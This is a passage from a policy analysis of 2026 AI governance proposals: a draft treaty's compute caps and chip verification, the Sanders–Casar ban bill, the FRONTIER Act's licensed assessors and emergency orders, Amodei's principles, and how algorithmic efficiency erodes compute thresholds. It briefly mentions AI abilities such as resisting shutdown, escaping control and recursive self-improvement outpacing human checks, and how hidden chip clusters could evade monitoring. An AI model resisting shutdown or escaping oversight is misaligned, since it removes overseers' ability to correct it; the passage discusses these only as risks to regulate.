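All of these limits depend on governments knowing where the chips are. The draft treaty would give each country 120 days to find every cluster larger than 16 H100s, bring it into a declared facility and list the chips in a register, with serial numbers where available. Countries would have to update the register at least every 90 days, and give two weeks' notice and wait for approval before moving chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until the technical body had certified its destruction, so that nobody could report chips as scrap and use them elsewhere.

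Private owners could keep their large data centers, but people with small clusters might have to move their chips into a bigger facility and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues suggest that the American government could use its power to take private property for public use, which would require it to pay the owners compensation.

Inspectors would then have to distinguish forbidden training from permitted uses, such as running an existing model. They would need continuous physical access at first. Chips might later report their own activity, but Scher and colleagues think chips secure enough for this are two to five years away. Aguirre would require fast clusters to receive regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep running. According to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, manufacturers could add a simple version of chip licensing to existing hardware within a year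 through a software update, but determined owners could tamper with it or forge licenses. An owner could also get around a limit on each chip by splitting a large training run into many smaller ones.

Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into three tasks: preventing misuse of monitored chips, tracking new chips, and finding hidden ones. They expect governments could do the first two. If inspectors cannot tell what a monitored data center is doing, they can cut its power. New chips are easy to track because one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors and only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need. If tracking failed, governments could stop production.

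Hidden chips are much harder to deal with. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, has identified the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips, but it has located the facilities of only 15 percent. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Satellites can reliably spot a data center with about 10,000 H100s, which uses roughly 10 megawatts, because its cooling equipment is unusually large. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an automated classifier that found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones.

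The difficulty of enforcing a cap depends on how long a hidden cluster would need to break it. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's description of each size with the training times at 16 bits and 40 percent utilization:

| Hidden cluster | What an observer could see | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 H100s | Fits in a 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning | 10 months | 8 years | 800 years |
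| 1,000 H100s | Cooling units like those on hospitals and hotels | 1 month | 10 months | 80 years |
| 10,000 H100s | Large cooling plant, usually visible to satellites | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years |
| 100,000 H100s | Very hard to conceal | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |

A country could exceed the draft treaty's cap of 10^24 FLOP in a month with a cluster that satellites would probably miss. To exceed a cap of 10^27 in a reasonable time, it would need a facility that is very hard to hide. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute recognizes that higher caps are easier to monitor and that inspectors probably cannot reliably find clusters of 16 chips, but it gave more weight to keeping the cap well below the level at which AI might become dangerous. This is defensible, because a model trained with slightly more than the cap would probably not be a catastrophe. But 10,000 hidden chips could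 perform more than 10^26 operations in a year, over a hundred times the legal amount.

These estimates could be wrong in either direction. The figure of 10,000 chips comes from a single open study, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller facilities. But it applies only to facilities that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a government could hide clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, and they leave legal and commercial obstacles out of their analysis. Scher and colleagues would supplement satellites with protection for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers and inspections of suspicious sites. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the research they want to stop, which makes a secret project easier to detect through its staff than through its cooling equipment.

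Finding a violation would not necessarily stop it. The treaty does not eliminate chips, so a country that openly withdrew could quickly start a large training run. Other countries could respond with sanctions and eventually other means of disrupting the project.

### The Sanders–Casar bill

In September 2026, Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed to ban AI systems according to what they can do. Bernie Sanders is a senator and Greg Casar a member of the House of Representatives. Their published summary gives no amount of computation, and an AI system could fall under the ban in either of two ways:

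- It matches or exceeds human mental performance across a broad range of tasks, or someone could easily modify it to do so.
- It is capable enough to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which includes overthrowing or undermining the American government.

The second definition resembles the one in the draft treaty. The first is much wider, because a system would only have to match people, not surpass them. The summary does not specify which people, which tasks or how many tasks, so a prosecutor could argue that some existing systems already qualify. A company that broke the law would face the "corporate death penalty", presumably forced dissolution, and an individual would face up to 20 years in prison. The same penalties would apply to attempts to get around the rules.

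The bill would also pause "advanced AI development." The summary does not define the phrase or link it to computation. The only measure it mentions that could restrict hardware is export controls to prevent superintelligence abroad. Unless the law itself defines the phrase, a small company fine-tuning an open-weight model could not be sure whether it had to stop.

The pause would last until a new cabinet-level agency was operating and had set up rules and a process for reviewing models. No one could get out of it early by certifying that a model was safe, and the summary lists no exemptions for small firms, universities or the government. This makes it harder for a favored company to gain an advantage during the pause. Afterward, that would depend on the review process. The agency would monitor the most advanced systems throughout their development and use, and supervise the removal of dangerous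 abilities, such as resisting shutdown. But Sanders and Casar do not say whether a developer would need approval before training, before release or both, how long a review could take, or whether a company could appeal. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill specified all of these.

### Testing ability or counting operations

A ban based on a model's abilities directly targets what its supporters fear. It covers a dangerous model that took little computation to train, without restricting a large but harmless one, and it stays relevant as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues would also rather limit abilities, and they limit computation instead only because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before it exists.

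Under a ban, a company could comply with every rule it understood and still find at the end of training that it had created an illegal system. The Sanders–Casar bill would let the agency reduce this risk by testing a model repeatedly during training and stopping the training as the model approached the limit. But this would help only if abilities appeared gradually and the tests detected them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* adds that tests for known dangers cannot reveal unknown ones.

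With a compute limit, a developer knows in advance whether a training run is legal, and foreign inspectors can check compliance by monitoring chips, whereas two governments could argue indefinitely about whether a model matches human performance. This matters most for a treaty between rivals, since neither would let the other be the sole judge of what a model can do. The drawback is that the draft treaty would have banned models such as Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3, which its drafters did not consider dangerous enough in themselves to ban.

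The two methods can be combined. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests using broad ability tests to decide when to change a compute threshold. If a new model matched the previous best with less computation, the threshold would fall. Aguirre sorts models by autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system strong in two of these would need registration before training, and one strong in all three would need government approval of its safety plan, whatever its size. Developers would have to predict these qualities before training, so only the cap of 10^27 FLOP would apply without such a prediction.

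## American plans of 2026 that rely on licensed checkers

A ban on dangerous AI abilities works only if someone can determine whether a model has them, and a developer's safety promises offer little assurance unless an outsider checks them. Several American plans of 2026 would give both tasks to independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that the government licenses to assess AI developers.

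The most detailed plan is the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on July 23 with four colleagues from both parties. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that it grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that the two released in June and then split into separate bills.

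### Three tiers of developers

The bill covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. The official text prints the threshold as "10✖26", which read literally would be 260 operations, but the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* gives it correctly. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. Two further tiers depend on the size of the company, and each adds duties to those of the tier below:

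| Tier | Size test, over the previous 36 months | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | None | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and AI development spending of at least $1 billion | Register; publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly outside audit; report on the risks of internal use every three months |
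| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and AI development spending of at least $10 billion | Hire an IVO for continuing assessment, with a report at least every six months |

The amounts are totals for three years, so a company could reach the large tier with average revenue of $17 million a year, far less than the $500 million a year that makes a developer "large" in California. The June draft had also used $500 million, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The lower figure would cover more of the well-funded start-ups with few sales that California's revenue test leaves out, but not all of them, because a company must meet both the spending and revenue tests. A laboratory that had spent $10 billion and sold nothing would be an ordinary frontier developer, which would have to publish a report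 with each model but would not need a safety framework or an audit.

The bill places no obligations on developers below 10^26 training operations, however dangerous their models. Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10^25, and specialized tools like MegaSyn would be exempt. Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor, defended this focus in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), saying that the bill was aimed at "the handful of companies" that build the most powerful models and would let smaller innovators spend their time on new technology instead of red tape.

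A start-up could still come under the bill by accident. Like Senator Romney's bill of 2024, it sets no minimum for fine-tuning, so a small company that adapted someone else's open-weight model could count as a frontier developer if the original had used more than 10^26 operations. The definition is ambiguous, though, and might cover only companies that used that much computation themselves. Even if the start-up were covered, it would have to submit only model reports and incident reports.

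The bill has no exemption for universities or open-source projects. Under the bill, releasing a model's weights can require a new risk assessment and public report. A developer that releases a model only to partners bound by confidentiality may delay publishing the report for security reasons but must send it to the government in the meantime.

Under the bill, a large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model without a current registration statement on file. This requirement resembles a license, but the statement contains only names, addresses, owners and contacts, and officials have no power to reject a complete one. The fine for operating without a statement is $10,000 a day, compared with up to $1 million a day for breaking the bill's safety duties.

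### What the IVO would assess

In a large developer's yearly audit, the auditor checks whether the company has followed its own safety framework. A company that followed a weak framework could get a clean report, although the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for the framework. The IVO that assesses a very large developer must judge whether the framework, the company's management and its precautions are good enough. It also examines models that the company uses only internally, which the European rules cover less clearly.

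Under the bill, precautions are good enough if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon, harmful acts without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control.

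This test could permit great danger. Suppose an IVO expected a model to bring $50 billion in benefits and saw a 1 percent chance of an accident costing $1 trillion. The expected loss would be $10 billion, so the model would pass. The people harmed by the accident might also receive little of the benefit. An absolute limit on risk would avoid this, but it would require an accurate probability of disaster, which nobody can calculate for a new kind of system. The bill's test requires the same probability and also an estimate of economic benefits, which safety testers have no special skill in making.

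An assessment would proceed as follows:

1. The IVO gets access to the company's unredacted records, staff and systems. The company may impose narrow security rules to protect its secrets, and the IVO must report any serious restriction on its work.
2. The IVO sends its report to the company and the Commerce Department at the same time, with any corrections it recommends.
3. The company has 14 days to describe what it has done or will do in response.
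4. The IVO has seven more days to say whether that is adequate.
5. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company sends the department its response and the IVO's opinion. It also publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

If the IVO learns something that invalidates its earlier findings, it has seven days to file a supplement. The department can also order an extra assessment at any time, for instance to check whether another assessor would reach the same result.

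The bill is weakest after step four. An IVO may find a company's response inadequate, but it cannot stop the company from training or releasing a model. The bill fines companies that withhold records or miss a report, but lists no penalty for rejecting a recommendation. The department could make some corrections mandatory through its regulations. Otherwise, officials could not intervene until a risk was "imminent". Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the IVO model, praised the bill but asked for a change that would let the government push companies to fix known problems earlier.

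### How an assessor gets and loses its license

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license the IVOs under rules due 180 days after the bill became law. An applicant would have to submit a plan describing its tests and methods, its procedure for prescribing corrections, its staff's qualifications, any subcontractors, and how it would keep its methods up to date. The Under Secretary could grant a license only after finding that every element of the plan was adequate and that the applicant had demonstrated its independence from the AI industry.

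The bill leaves most of the definition of independence to regulations, which must cover conflicts of interest, require IVOs to disclose their funding and revenue, and make them review their staff and leaders for ties to the industry. For the simpler yearly audit, the bill itself bans either party from having a financial interest in the other and bans any payment that depends on the result. It does not apply these bans to IVOs, although a later rule could.

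The Under Secretary must revoke a license on finding any of the following:

- The IVO's plan is materially misleading or inaccurate.
- The IVO has departed from its plan in a way that seriously weakens its work, or has broken its other duties.
- A change has compromised its independence.
- New technology has made its methods obsolete.
- Models that it verified do not keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level.

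On the last ground, an IVO can keep its license by proving that it identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to carry out. This gives an IVO good reason to document the problems it finds.

However, IVOs would have a financial incentive to be lenient. Each developer chooses its own IVO and would presumably pay it, so a developer could look for a lenient one. Because only a handful of companies are required to hire an IVO, losing a single client could take away a large part of an IVO's income. Fathom expects competition to raise standards instead, because rival IVOs would improve their methods and those whose work failed in practice would lose their licenses. This depends on failures being visible. Catastrophes are rare even among careless companies, so a lenient IVO may go years without one and may win clients from a stricter IVO in that time.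 Repeat assessments ordered by the department would be a better check than waiting for an accident.

A licensed IVO would also be almost immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed. A victim could sue only for death or serious physical injury, and would have to prove willful misconduct with clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that followed the department's rules could not be guilty of willful misconduct. Without some protection, few organizations would assess a model that might cause a billion dollars in damage. But the bill protects even careless assessors, so the threat of revocation would have to deter carelessness with almost no help from the threat of lawsuits. The developer gets no such immunity, and a good assessment would not give it a defense under the bill if it were sued over harm from its model.

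The Government Accountability Office would report every year on the market for IVOs. It would count the licensed bodies, assess whether they could meet demand, look for barriers to entry and examine whether they were really independent. The first report would be due a year after the bill became law, probably too soon to learn much, because very large developers would not have to hire an IVO until a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first one able to take a client. That would be about 18 months after enactment, even if the rules came out on time and a license followed immediately. The bill sets no deadline for the first license, so without a qualified applicant the duty would never begin.

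### Thresholds that officials can raise but not lower

The Under Secretary could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, and would have to consider an increase at least every two years. Only Congress could lower them.

The criteria are poorly suited to this one-way power. The Under Secretary must set each threshold where it best captures the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking account of better algorithms and hardware. Better algorithms let a developer reach a dangerous ability with less computation, which is a reason to lower the compute threshold. An official who followed the criteria might conclude that 10^26 had become too high but be unable to lower it.

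The restriction assures small companies that an agency will not extend the duties to them without a vote in Congress, and inflation alone would justify raising the dollar amounts from time to time. These are reasonable grounds for applying the restriction to revenue and spending, but they are weaker for computation, because the size tests already exempt most small companies from the expensive duties.

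### Emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. An IVO that found such a risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. The power would cover all three tiers, including the laboratory with large investments and no sales.

The Secretary could first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment. The developer would get notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless the danger was too urgent. It would then have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. The Secretary would bear the burden of justifying the order. A provisional order would expire after 45 days at most. A final order would require written findings and last 90 days, and the Secretary could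 renew it only by making new findings. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and deliberate violations could bring ten years in prison.

An order would also cover modified versions of the model and, by default, new models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer could not avoid the order by distilling the suspended model into another one.

These procedures address some complaints about the government's suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026. An order would have to describe the danger, the restrictions and the conditions for lifting them. The bill would also make this process the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

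It would not have prevented a similar episode, however. The June suspension lasted 18 days, well within the limit for a provisional order. Congress would get a copy of such an order within three days, but the Secretary would be required to publish only final orders and decisions to lift an order, so the public might first hear of a suspension when it ended. Courts could not review a provisional order until a final order followed, with a narrow exception for constitutional claims. Officials might still use export controls if they justified a restriction on other grounds, such as foreign access to technology.

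The Secretary, a political appointee, would not need the agreement of the Under Secretary, whose office would have the expertise. In a real emergency, one person may have to decide quickly. The danger of favoritism comes afterward, when the Secretary decides whether a developer has met the conditions for resuming. The developer could, however, apply for release and get a written answer within 14 days.

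### The override of state law

As introduced, the bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at laws such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. States could still enforce laws that apply to everyone, regulate businesses that use AI, protect children, and decide what their own agencies buy.

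The bill's override of state laws covers more companies than the federal duties that would replace them. It protects any company that builds an AI model, including those whose models fall far below 10^26 operations. The bill would apparently forbid a state from requiring a company with a model of 5 × 10^25 operations to publish its tests of whether the model can help with biological weapons, yet it would require nothing of that company. Because officials could only raise the federal threshold, the override would leave a growing class of capable models outside both federal and state rules on catastrophic risk.

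The June draft's override covered more kinds of state law than the July bill's, but it expired after three years unless Congress renewed it. The July bill has no expiry date. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, objected even to three years, calling it "a lifetime in AI" at a panel (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, replied on the same panel that companies need consistent rules and that conflicting ones burden small businesses most. His association counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). These figures are of little use in judging the FRONTIER Act, because they cover all kinds of AI laws and the bill would leave many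 kinds alone. Small businesses also don't usually train models with 10^26 operations. Schruers's argument is stronger for the largest developers, who might otherwise have to prepare separate frameworks, audits and incident reports for each state. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, proposed that Congress match the strongest state protections, which would give companies a common standard without weakening those protections.

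### State laws on auditors and certificates

Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits of frontier developers. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* identifies this requirement as the law's main difference from the California and New York laws. The federal FRONTIER Act would also require independent audits, and it would raise the penalties. Zweifel-Keegan puts the maximum total liability under the state laws at $1 million to $3 million, while a company that broke the federal rules for 30 days could owe $30 million for a single violation.

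Governor Newsom signed two California bills on outside checking, SB 813 and AB 1405, in September 2026. A 2025 draft of SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, would have let developers choose whether to have their models certified by an approved private body. A developer sued over an injury or property damage could have cited the certification as a defense. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have required auditors to enroll with a state agency and let the public report auditors' misconduct to that agency.

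A legal defense gives companies a reason to seek certification without forcing them to. It also makes the certifier's judgment worth a lot of money, and if a certificate is mistaken, the person who was hurt bears the loss. The FRONTIER Act avoids this by making assessment mandatory for the largest developers, so it doesn't need to reward them for accepting it. Its override of state law bars new obligations on developers, but it might leave room for both kinds of state scheme, because a voluntary certificate imposes no obligation and an enrollment rule applies to the auditor.

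### A standards body paid for by industry

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed in July 2026 that the AI industry fund a standards body. Under the FRONTIER Act, each developer picks its own assessor, so it could threaten to switch to a more lenient one. Developers could not make that threat if they all paid into the same body. A single body could also apply the same tests to every model, whereas competing IVOs might use different ones.

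But the largest companies would presumably pay the most, and they also employ many of the people who know enough to write the standards. If a single body set poor standards, every developer would be affected at once, whereas the Under Secretary could revoke one IVO's license and leave the others working. A compulsory fee collected by the government would give the companies less control over the money, but their technical staff would still be needed.

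### Amodei's five principles

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, set out a more demanding plan in two stages. In June 2026, Anthropic published a framework for federal regulation alongside his essay "Policy on the AI Exponential". *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, an article in The Decoder, describes the framework, which would cover companies that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The compute threshold is a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's. The spending test means the framework would also cover a heavily funded laboratory with no sales. Anthropic wanted these criteria reviewed at least yearly and eventually based on capability instead of computation, since it expects dangerous models to need less computation over time.

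On November 30, Amodei followed with "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2". It offers five principles for laws on companies at or near the frontier, which Mynavi News lists in *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese report:

1. Companies must assess risks before they release a model, and also when they start to train a new frontier model or to use one internally. They must disclose serious incidents.
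2. Government agencies, or outside bodies that they license, must test and audit models. If a model poses an unacceptable risk, the authorities can block its release, training or internal use under clear procedures.
3. Independent evaluators must work inside the companies with access close to that of employees.
4. A much more capable new model must wait 60 to 90 days before it may help improve the next generation, and an agency can extend the wait.
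5. Safety and security must meet standards that rise with a model's abilities, and the authorities can block training or deployment if they do not.

Amodei rejects a pause in AI development like the one in the Sanders–Casar bill, but his plan gives the government much more power than the FRONTIER Act does. Under the second and fifth principles, officials could stop a model because its developer had not met a standard, without having to show that a catastrophe was imminent. That would fill the gap Fathom identified. Amodei also wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and opposes any rule that protects a company from lawsuits merely because it complied with AI legislation.

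In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with much of this but doubts that the first three principles would have much force. He thinks a company could write a risk report that satisfied the law and revealed little. As a warning, he cites the separate document Anthropic wrote for California's SB 53 alongside its existing safety policy. The large developers already test their models, and Mowshowitz wants Amodei to explain what would make compulsory tests more than a formality. The power to block a model would help, but only if officials have written standards that a model can fail.

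Mowshowitz bases his criticism of the third principle on what happened after Anthropic and OpenAI promised evaluators employee-like access. He reports that the companies are giving evaluators less access than the promise implied, partly because even a well-meaning company has trade secrets to protect. The FRONTIER Act would help because it gives IVOs a legal right to the records, staff and systems they need and fines a company that refuses, though it too lets companies protect their secrets.

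Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, also objects that Amodei spends pages on making AI behave and none on controlling the regulators who could shut it down, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The principles call for clear procedures but don't describe them. The FRONTIER Act specifies written reasons, hearings, expiry dates and an eventual appeal to a court. Legislators could attach similar limits to the broader power Amodei wants. These limits would matter more for that power, since officials would use it more often than one reserved for emergencies.

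### The wait before a model may help build its successor

The fourth principle, the most original, is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors without human involvement. If each new model speeds up work on the next, progress could outrun people's ability to check it. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor and says it would keep people involved and give them time for more safety tests and better protection, as translated by the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος in *Anthropic* (2026).

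Some evidence supports the concern. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. METR's researchers believed that help from AI explained much of the speedup.

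Anthropic is trying a shorter version, less than a quarter of the minimum that Amodei wants for everyone. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on making the next generation more capable. It may still use the model for safety and security work if it considers the model safe for internal use. Separately, the company has postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

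A waiting period has an advantage over a compute limit because it addresses the feedback directly, however much computation a model took to train. The company can also sell the model in the meantime if the model meets the other rules. But a regulator would have to settle several matters that a compute limit avoids.

One question is which models must wait. The rule would apply only to a large gain in ability, so a company could avoid it by releasing many small improvements. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, 2026. If each had needed to wait 60 days, the first could not have helped improve the fourth. But if none was a large enough step beyond the one before, the rule would not have applied. A regulator could close this loophole by comparing each new model with the best one from several months earlier.

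The exemption for safety research is also hard to police. Work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and more useful, and a programmer can use the same model for both purposes on the same day. Inspectors who saw only finished models could not tell which purpose the work served. The evaluators in Amodei's third principle might be able to, if they really had an employee's access to code and records.

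Even with perfect compliance, most of the automation would remain. During the wait, a company could keep using its previous model for research, and that model might be only a few months older. The rule would delay the newest model's contribution by two or three months per generation, which would slow the loop but not stop it. This is consistent with Amodei's description of the rule as a speed limit, but it limits how much the rule can improve safety.

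Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a 90-day delay equals a quarter to a half of that lead. But the company would lose less than 90 days of progress, because its staff, older models and computers would keep working. It would lose the most if new models were already doing most of the research, but the danger the delay is meant to reduce would also be greatest then.

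### Where the federal bill stands in December 2026

Obernolte had hoped the House Energy and Commerce Committee would hold a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and the House could vote in December on a package that included it. Democrats then won both chambers of Congress on November 3. On November 19, Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. The full text had not appeared by November 29. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) raises the question of who would decide whether a state law was "more protective". A state law might, for example, set a lower compute threshold but require a weaker audit.

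The revised bill would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, but the reported changes do not include Amodei's waiting period. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him, according to Politico reporting summarized by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. H.R. 9925 will expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless it becomes law first. If it expires, Trahan would have to introduce her version as a new bill in a House where Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 seats.

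## Whether a fixed number keeps its meaning

Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could raise the threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it, and the European Union has kept its 2024 threshold of 10^25. The numbers have stayed the same, but the models above and below them have changed. Each year developers can train more capable models with the same amount of compute, and they can also improve a model in ways that add little or nothing to its training compute.

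### Why the same computation buys more each year

Researchers measure this progress as a reduction in the computation needed for a given result. If a developer can match last year's model with a third of the computation, algorithmic efficiency has tripled. Some reductions come from better designs, such as the transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, which replaced an older type called the LSTM after 2017. Others come from dividing computation better between the size of the model and the amount of text it is trained on. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues showed that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they used. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, calculate that correcting this imbalance reduced the computation needed by a factor of two to four.

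Better data may matter more than either. Anson Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published by Epoch AI, compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. If training efficiency had grown tenfold every year, DeepSeek-V3's training would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, but the two designs are not different enough to explain such a gap. Over the same period, developers learned to filter their training text carefully and to add examples written by other models.

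### How fast efficiency improves

The most cited estimate is that the computation needed to train a language model to a given score at predicting text fell about threefold a year, halving about every eight months. Ho and colleagues compared how well 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text in standard collections, then fitted a scaling law in which each passing year has the same effect as extra parameters and data. The conference version of their paper gives a 90 percent interval of 2 to 22 months for the halving time, equivalent to a fall of 1.5 to 64 times a year. The estimate covers only pre-training, and it assumes that all laboratories are equally efficient at any given date, an assumption Ho now calls "clearly false".

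A second estimate, from December 2025, is about six times a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on one scale of ability by combining their scores on 38 tests. To separate better methods from greater computation, they looked at three families of Meta's Llama models. Within a family, the models share the same methods and data, so differences in ability should come mainly from computation. The yearly saving is then:

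yearly saving = e^(Δb ÷ k)

Here Δb is the yearly rise in ability at constant computation, which was 0.297 points, and k is the rise in ability when computation grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). The average k was 0.168, which means the computation needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of about 5.9 each year. But this estimate is very sensitive to k. Using k from the Llama 2 family alone gives a factor of 4, using k from Llama 3.1 gives 20, and the full range is 1 to 50.

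The highest estimate is for catching up, which means reaching an ability that another model has already shown. It comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who co-wrote the draft treaty. For each level on an index of test scores, Scher measured how fast the smallest amount of training compute that any model had used to reach it fell between 2023 and 2025. The median decline was 16-fold a year, and an average with subjective weights was close to 60-fold.

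Results for single levels of ability ranged from about 2 to 30,000 times a year, and some were based on only two models. A critic discussing *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* called the method unreliable and noted that newer models may have been trained for the tests. But the critic agreed that three times a year is too low for catch-up progress, and forecast a roughly 13-fold fall over the next year for one level of ability. Scher's own overall guess is 20 times a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 200.

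The speed of catching up matters more for a compute threshold, because a regulator needs to know when other developers will be able to match a regulated model with less computation. Ho's best guess is that the computation needed, counting all training including the work after pre-training, falls by a factor of 10 each year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50.

### The decay of a threshold

If efficiency improves at a steady rate, the computation needed for a given ability is:

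computation after t years = original computation ÷ (yearly gain)^t

For an ability that takes 10^25 FLOP today, this gives:

| Yearly gain | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Time to fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 25 months |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^22 | 15 months |
| 16 times | 6.3 × 10^23 | 3.9 × 10^22 | 2.4 × 10^21 | 10 months |

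The European threshold is two and a half years old. To cover the same abilities in December 2026 as it did in June 2024, it would have to be about 6.4 × 10^23 FLOP if training efficiency tripled each year, or 1.1 × 10^23 if it grew sixfold. The lower figure is close to the level at which the European Commission starts to treat a model as general-purpose.

Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn describe another example, an American rule on investment in Chinese AI companies. Since January 2025, the Treasury Department has prohibited certain deals that involve systems trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and has required notice of certain deals above 10^23. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, an ability that took 10^25 FLOP when the rule began would drop below the notice threshold in a little over four years. If it falls sixfold, that would take about two and a half years.

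These calculations assume that small training runs benefit from better methods as much as large ones do. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by removing improvements from a small transformer and measuring how much more computation it needed. Most improvements reduced computation by less than a factor of two, and all of them together by less than a factor of ten, far short of the factor of 22,000 that the rate of Ho and colleagues implies for 2012 to 2023.

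The advantage of switching from LSTMs to transformers, by contrast, grew with the size of the training run. According to Epoch AI, it was about 6-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. When Gundlach and colleagues extended this trend to the large training runs of 2023, they could account for a total gain of 3,360-fold. Together, the switch to transformers and the new balance between model size and data made up 88 percent of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

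If this is right, a developer with little computation gains less from better methods than a leading developer does, and the lower figures in the table exaggerate how far a threshold decays. But the evidence is thin, because the experiments stopped at about 10^18 FLOP and the conclusion is about training runs thousands of times larger. Real models also show substantial gains. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores far better on the MMLU exam. From this, Epoch AI derives an efficiency gain of two to five times a year. Even if efficiency only doubled each year, the computation needed for a given ability would fall to an eighth in three years.

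### Ability gained without crossing the line

A model can also become more capable after training, when people use it. Developers can let it reason for longer, have it try a problem many times and keep the best answer, or connect it to tools and a lasting memory. None of this counts as training. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) suggests that an ability which needs 10^26 FLOP of training when a model answers at once might need only 10^24 if the model does enough work when used. These figures are illustrative, not measured. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the benefit of early reasoning models was equivalent to about ten times the pre-training compute.

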